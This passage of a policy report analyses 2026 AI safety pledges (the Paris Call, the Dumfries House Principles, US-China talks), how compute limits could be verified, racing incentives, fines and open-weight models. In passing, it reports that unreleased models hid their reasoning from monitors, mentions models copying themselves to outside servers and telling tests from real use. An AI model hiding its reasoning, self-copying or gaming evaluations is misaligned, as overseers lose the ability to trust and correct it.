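The first demand is addressed to companies, which is odd because the people who signed the text run governments, and only a government can make testing mandatory. Companies can drop a promise to test their models, as several have done. In eight of the 20 countries, the EU's AI Act already requires developers to evaluate the largest models. The other countries could pass their own laws or start with something smaller. For example, the Emirati foreign minister, who signed the call, could have asked the Technology Innovation Institute about its safety framework. The institute, which Abu Dhabi's government funds, promised the framework in Seoul but had not published it by December 2025.

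No institution can react to a threshold that nobody has set, so the third demand depends on work that the Seoul ministers never finished. "Explore" is also a very light duty, which a government could meet by commissioning a study. The call sets no deadline, although the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had asked for an international agreement by the end of 2026.

Even so, it was unusual for so many heads of government to ask for compulsory tests and outside access in the same text. Most of their countries have no frontier developer, so they have little influence over how models are trained, but developers do have customers there. If Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and the rest made the same tests a condition of sale, skipping the tests would be expensive for developers, but the signatories didn't say they would do this.

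### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Companies as well as governments signed the next declaration, the Paris Call, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. Its text, which the Dutch government published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), has three parts: a common framework for evaluation, responsibility for everyone involved in AI, and the sharing of information about incidents.

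| Subject | Who promises | Verb | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risk | Everyone | "are committed to establishing" | Who will write it, and by when |
| Publishing the results of evaluations | Everyone | "agree to publish" | Which results are too sensitive |
| Obeying safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Everyone | "commit to ensure" | What happens where there are none |
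| Disclosing a model's abilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | When, and in how much detail |
| Supporting independent evaluation | Developers | "commit", but only "where appropriate" | Whether the evaluators get in |
| Being able to shut models down | Developers | "commit to implement" | When to do it |
| Removal of safeguards from models | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | What to do about it |
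| Real-time monitoring, red-teaming, and protection for internal researchers | Developers | "recognize the importance" | Whether to do any of it |
| Legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | Whether to change the law |
| Classifying and sharing serious incidents | Everyone | "recognize the value" | Whether a new mechanism is needed |
| Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" | By when |

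A signatory that only recognises or acknowledges something has not promised to act. This distinction matters most for incidents. The third part opens with a commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning, but the signatories then only recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The paragraph does not say whom a developer's employee should call after a hack.

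The effect of the much stronger-sounding promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" depends on each country's law. The AI Act already binds developers in France, Finland and the Netherlands, but developers have nothing to comply with in countries whose authorities have set no standards.

In their promise on evaluation, the developers use "appropriate" twice in one sentence and say their support will be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gives evaluators very little could fairly claim to meet that condition by continuing to do so.

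### Shutdown, publication and whistleblowers

The commitment on shutdown is clearer than most of the others. Developers will build fail-safe mechanisms to restrict, pause or stop "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. The Call for Control does not mention training or internal use. But the shutdown commitment does not specify when developers must use these mechanisms, so a company could build them and never use them.

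The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model on other people's computers, including any that the model has made of itself on an outside server. Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, let people download many of their models and cannot switch off those copies. Even when a model can be switched off, someone has to know there is a reason to do it. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face hack only when the victim told it, days later.

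An outside evaluator could test this promise with an unannounced drill, though the signatories did not agree to one. The evaluator would ask the company to stop every running copy of one internal model, and would time how long the last copy takes to stop.

All the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. Some exception for sensitive findings is necessary, since a full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would be dangerous. But under the current wording, each signatory decides which of its own findings are sensitive, and an embarrassing finding can easily look like a sensitive one. It would help if signatories at least listed every evaluation they had run and marked the ones whose results they had withheld, so that readers would know how much was missing.

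The governments' clearest promise of their own is to give whistleblowers secure, confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks on reasonable grounds. The EU has already opened one under the AI Act, and the other governments could do so fairly quickly. The text also promises protection from retaliation, which is harder to provide because it depends on the law where the whistleblower works. Most employees of OpenAI and Anthropic work in the United States, whose government did not sign. If a researcher in San Francisco reported a concern to the French government and the company then fired them, French law would offer little protection.

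### Who signed, and what the critics said

The lists of signatories differ. The Dutch copy, dated 10 November, names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also names nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), a copy from the day before, leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups. According to Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), the French presidency listed twelve states on 10 November, including Kenya but not the United Kingdom or Japan.

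Some lists are longer because the declaration was open to new signatures, but that doesn't explain why Britain was on one government's list and missing from another's on the same day. Two days later, Britain and Norway issued a separate statement covering AI security, international governance and other subjects, the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

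*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Technomedia also lists xAI as a non-signatory. Google, Meta and xAI had all signed the Seoul commitments, whose promise to halt dangerous models is firmer than anything in the Paris Call.

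CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. The group had already criticised the AI Act on similar grounds. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* points out that nobody may sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, whereas AI developers set their own levels of acceptable risk and assess themselves against them. This describes the Act fairly, although developers who sign the EU's code of practice accept outside evaluation in most cases.

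Technomedia notes that the Paris Call has no timetable or sanctions, and asks who could make a developer postpone a launch if an independent test found a danger. The Commission can restrict a model within the EU under the AI Act, but the Paris Call gives nobody that power elsewhere.

### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace for the ten Dumfries House Principles on AI. They grew out of a meeting he had convened in September at Dumfries House in Scotland, and confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, organised afterwards. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system" but to frame human values and limits that people might use to judge their choices.

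According to ABC News, the principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and always under human control, because the "stakes are ultimate". They also call for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Nobody could hold a company to the pledge of honest models, and it isn't certain that any company has made it. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 2026) cites the BBC for a list of signatories that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, but finds it unclear whether the principles are binding, whereas the Ditchley Foundation calls the companies participants. Axios had reported in November that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI hid their reasoning from the people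 monitoring them, so if the companies did promise honest models, some had trouble keeping that promise from the start.

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles but said that engineers had to put them into practice, which would mean making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. Despite its qualifications, the Paris Call at least assigns separate duties to developers and governments.

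### An agreement that nobody wrote down

The United States and China joined neither the September call nor the Paris Call, but they have discussed AI with each other. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

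Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

Leaders sometimes discuss an idea before their officials negotiate the wording, so this may still lead to an agreement. But if either army later let a system choose its own targets, its government could deny having agreed to anything, or say that "involved" meant only that a general had approved the software a year earlier. Joe Biden and Xi did better in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House published that in its account of the meeting.

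### How rivals could check on each other

Even after signing a text, each government would want to know whether the other was keeping to it. The word "verification" appears once each in the Dutch copy of the Paris Call and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in a list of areas that urgently need results. The Canadian copy has the same list without the word. The leaders who signed the Call for Control wanted a new institution to "enable verification", but did not explain how it would work.

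The promise Bessent described would be among the hardest to check. A drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a programmer can switch between the two in minutes. Even an inspector who saw the approval button could not tell whether the officer reviews any information before pressing it.

A limit on training is more promising because training needs a lot of equipment. Suppose the United States and China agreed to tell each other before training any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. If one modern chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, it would need about 11.6 million days to train a model at that limit. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 116,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 230 megawatts, as much as roughly 190,000 American homes.

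A site of that size is hard to hide because satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and power lines, and neither government needs the other's permission to do this. A developer could spread the work over several smaller sites, though the slower connections between them would make training less efficient. It could also use a well-known commercial data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual.

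Inspectors would therefore have to find out what the chips are doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally log a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and repeat small parts of the training to check that the logged fingerprints matched the record. A fingerprint does not reveal the weights.

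Inspectors can check a small random sample of chips. If a data centre has a million chips and 116,000 of them are being used for a secret model, checking 50 at random gives a 99.8 percent chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.884⁵⁰). If only 1 percent of the chips are used for the secret model, inspectors need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

But this only works for chips the inspectors know about. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could register new chips as they leave the production line. Finding the millions already sold would take much longer, and China would have to open the factories that make its own chips. Each side would also have to trust the logging device. Beijing would suspect an American device of spying, and Washington would worry that Chinese engineers could tamper with it because the chips would be in their own building. Neither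 government is likely to let the other's inspectors into a military data centre.

Counting operations can also miss the danger. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improve. And the hacks of summer 2026 resulted from how companies ran their agents during tests, which has little to do with the size of a training run. Somebody would have to work inside a rival's laboratory to check that it supervises its agents properly. Evaluators from a third country that both sides trust might be acceptable one day, but American companies have only just started to admit American evaluators.

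Satellites can already monitor large sites, and registration of new chips could probably begin within a year or two if both governments wanted it. Tamper-resistant logs would take longer because they require modified chips and regular access to the buildings. As a modest start, each government could give the other a list of its data centres above 100 megawatts. The other could check the list against its own satellite images, without sending anyone across a border, and ask about any building missing from it.

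## Why commitments stay vague or go unkept

A company can sincerely want to keep a safety promise and still break it when a rival is about to launch a better model. A company that foresees this before signing has a reason to ask for wording that leaves it a way out. Governments face much the same temptation when they negotiate with rival countries.

### A race between two companies

Suppose companies A and B have each promised to test their next model for three months before releasing it. Each can wait for the tests to finish or release the model early. The numbers are illustrative and show what each outcome is worth to the two companies.

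| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A rushes | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

If B waits, A gets 10 by rushing instead of 8. If B rushes, A gets 5 by rushing instead of 3. Rushing is worth 2 more to A whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both rush and get 5 each, although each would have got 8 if both had kept their promises.

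A penalty can change this. If a regulator catches a company that rushes with probability p and fines it F, the company loses p × F on average. Waiting is better only if p × F exceeds 2. A regulator that catches half of all violations needs a fine above 4, and one that catches a tenth needs a fine above 20.

Vague wording makes a penalty less likely, because the regulator has to find out what the company did and then prove that it broke the promise. Adding "as appropriate" to a promise can therefore protect a company as much as a smaller fine would.

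The model leaves out customers and reputation. A company that rushes out a faulty AI system may lose business, which would reduce the 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that competition does not always reduce safety, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can encourage companies to be more careful.

It also leaves out repetition. A and B release new models every few months, and each could decide to wait until the other rushes, then rush from then on. The first company to rush would gain 2 once and lose 3 in every later round, because both would get 5 instead of 8. Rushing is worthwhile only if the company values each round at less than 40 percent of the one before. Companies that can see whether the other is waiting may therefore keep a promise even if nobody enforces it.

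*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the better of their AI models gets too far ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, the leader pauses to let safety or its rival catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A promise without penalties could be most useful here, because it gives each firm a reason to expect restraint. But real executives disagree about how high the risk is, and one who thinks it is low will want to race.

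Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a rule applied to all companies could reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the main example, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that slowed all three companies would extend the time to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If they instead had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

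Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from another group's scenario and adjusted the model to fit them, so they are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful than the numbers. When one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a common rule. In this model, the White House accord does not slow the race because the accord sets no limit on speed.

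Some evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could take one safe step or one and a half unsafe steps. The unsafe option also paid more immediately but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often players chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it.

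The researchers had not planned the analysis behind those last two findings in advance, and the players were not running companies. Still, the findings suggest that seeing a rival comply may persuade a company more than another warning about risk.

The best remedy for the race is a common rule enforced by someone other than the companies. Such a rule would delay useful models along with dangerous ones, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms. Applying the rule only above a high level of capability would reduce both problems.

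### Fines worth a few minutes of revenue

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, or about $185 million a day. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals about eight minutes of revenue. The EU can impose a fine of 3 percent of yearly turnover, which would be about $2 billion at that rate, or 11 days of revenue.

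Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter despite its revenue, but a company deciding whether to break a rule will compare the fine with what it would gain. Suppose launching a model a month early would raise that month's revenue by 5 percent, or about $280 million. A $1 million fine would not change the decision even if the company were certain to pay it, but a $2 billion fine would if the company thought its chance of paying was more than about one in seven.

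Waiting is also expensive for a company with large bills. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. It will owe much of this whether or not it has a new model to sell.

Fines should therefore rise with turnover, as the EU's do. But a company facing a $2 billion fine has a strong reason to hide an honest mistake, and will probably spend years fighting the decision in court. A large discount for companies that promptly report their own violations would reduce the incentive to hide them. Regulators could also order a company to withdraw the model, which would directly remove the gain from the violation but also hurt customers who depend on the model.

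### Precise rules and adaptable rules

Regulators can penalise only breaches they can prove, and safety tests often provide poor evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that systematic evaluations of AI agents' reliability are limited and lack standardisation. Testing before release can also miss faults that may appear only in real use. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, the results are even less certain.

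A precise rule can also test for the wrong capability. A developer might have promised in 2025 not to release any model that can find unknown security flaws in a major web browser. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Open-weight models* that a model called GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. An attacker can do this without finding any unknown flaws, because the fix reveals where the flaw is. Releasing GLM 5.3 could therefore endanger Firefox users without breaking the promise.

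Companies also have a reason to prepare for any test that decides whether they can sell a model. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that models anyone can download are roughly 4 to 6 months behind the best closed ones on public benchmarks, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap may be larger on private benchmarks because some developers have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, or because the private benchmarks cover harder skills.

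An adaptable rule, such as "use the best available tests", goes out of date more slowly than a specific one, but it usually leaves the choice of tests to the company.

The most promising compromise is to fix a limit, such as company X's limit on how much a model may help novices, and let an outside body keep revising the tests for it. The old tests would apply until new ones replaced them, so a delay could not leave the company without a rule. But results from different years would be harder to compare, and companies would lobby the people who choose the tests.

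Much of a commitment does not need this flexibility. Deadlines, the names of those who receive a report, and evaluators' access rights do not go out of date when models improve.

### What rivals and regulators cannot see

Secrecy is sometimes legitimate, but it makes promises harder to enforce because it lowers p.

It also weakens the restraint that comes from repetition. In the earlier game, suppose B needs two rounds to notice that A has rushed. A then gains 2 in each of those rounds before its losses begin. Waiting is still better only if A values each round at more than about 63 percent of the one before, up from 40 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, the longer a firm can hide a new capability inside the company, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain restraint.

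One remedy would be for each company to report its internal models' capabilities in confidence to a trusted body. That body would tell the other companies only whether everyone was within the agreed limits. It would be an obvious target for spies, and companies would have to trust its staff not to take what they learned to a competitor.

The body should also be careful about revealing who is ahead. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players took more risks when they were behind, so full openness might encourage a company to speed up once it learned how far its rival had got. Telling companies only whether the limits are being kept would avoid some of this, but they would have to take the body's word for it.

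### Too few inspectors

Even a company that hides nothing may avoid scrutiny if nobody has time to check what it does. The American testing institute's annual budget is $10 million, which is less than Anthropic's revenue over 80 minutes, and the institute also has to test other companies' models.

Suppose an institute has 30 testers, and a thorough evaluation takes six of them five weeks. The institute can complete about 50 evaluations a year if no one takes time off. If five developers each release a major model every two months, they release 30 models a year. Testing an early version of each model as well would require 60 evaluations, which is more than the institute can complete and leaves no one to develop new tests or investigate incidents.

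A legally required levy on developers could pay for more staff. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise about $68 million a year from Anthropic alone, based on its third-quarter revenue, which is nearly seven times the American institute's budget. But the institute's budget would then grow with the industry's sales, so it might hesitate to delay a profitable model. A fixed annual sum would reduce this conflict of interest. Neither version would quickly solve the shortage of people who know how to test these models, and the companies also want to hire them.

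### Models outside the agreement

A commitment does not bind developers who never signed it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU code. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. Moonshot cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that Kimi was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, based on when Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score of 337 on an index of model performance. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The method covers only models the public can use, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index, and the gap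 on private benchmarks is longer.

When the leading companies put strict safeguards on a new capability, a model with a similar capability may be available to download within three to ten months. This gives a signatory an excuse to break its promise, since a rival may soon release what the signatory is holding back. The excuse is weaker than it sounds, because three months can be enough to fix many of the software flaws that a model could exploit. The first company to build a model that might escape control also creates a new danger, however quickly others follow.

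Open weights and missing signatures are also separate problems. Amazon signed the Seoul commitments and the EU code and still published Ergo's weights.

As one remedy, Moonshot measured its model's ability to write working exploits and reduced it before releasing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Outsiders can check the result by testing the model themselves, which they cannot do with a closed company's internal models. But network defenders also lose a useful tool, and someone with enough skill may be able to train the ability back in. Governments could require such tests before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model. A general ban on open weights would be more reliable, but it would stop independent researchers from studying these models and leave small companies dependent on a few suppliers.

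Gan's model leads to an unexpected argument for openness. If every company published all its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, leave out some of the research and help foreign rivals. The model also covers only loss of control, so it provides little evidence about whether openness would help terrorists.

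### The chemical industry's promises

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Its main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve. Members had to keep reducing waste, for instance, but a company could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing.

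King and Lenox compared about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions reports that plants had to file with the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for the size and type of plant. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations, members improved more slowly, but the difference was not significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms.

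Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise progress that the programme had not caused. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes the underlying problem as free riding. When self-regulation fails, the whole industry is often harmed, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others.

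A later comparison by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, is even less favourable. They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the kinds of firm that joined. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants.

Responsible Care seems to have been better at preventing accidents than at reducing pollution, although estimates of the effect on accidents vary widely with the statistical method. One possible reason is that an explosion damages a company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. AI companies may similarly be better at fixing faults that annoy customers than at reducing a small chance of a catastrophe for everyone else.

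The industry responded to criticism by replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a security programme that outsiders would verify, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members had to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

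These results suggest that audits alone may not make AI companies safer. A likely explanation for the results is that certifiers mostly examined how companies managed their work, not how much they polluted. In the Gujarat experiment, where auditing did reduce pollution, the auditors measured emissions. The audits of company controls under the White House accord could be more like certification than like the Gujarat audits.

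King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish each other. Their example is the American nuclear industry, whose own safety body twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King adds in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes often have impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules.

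An AI standards body could copy this arrangement, but companies might tell it less if they knew it could report them. Regulation had also reduced competition between nuclear companies, an advantage the AI industry lacks. But AI developers are few, so they can watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms could.

AI companies' safety commitments are harder for outsiders to check than the chemical industry's were. American chemical plants already had to report their toxic emissions every year, so King and Lenox could find out whether Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, worked. Researchers have no comparable record of AI companies' dangerous incidents, and California will publish only an anonymised summary of them.
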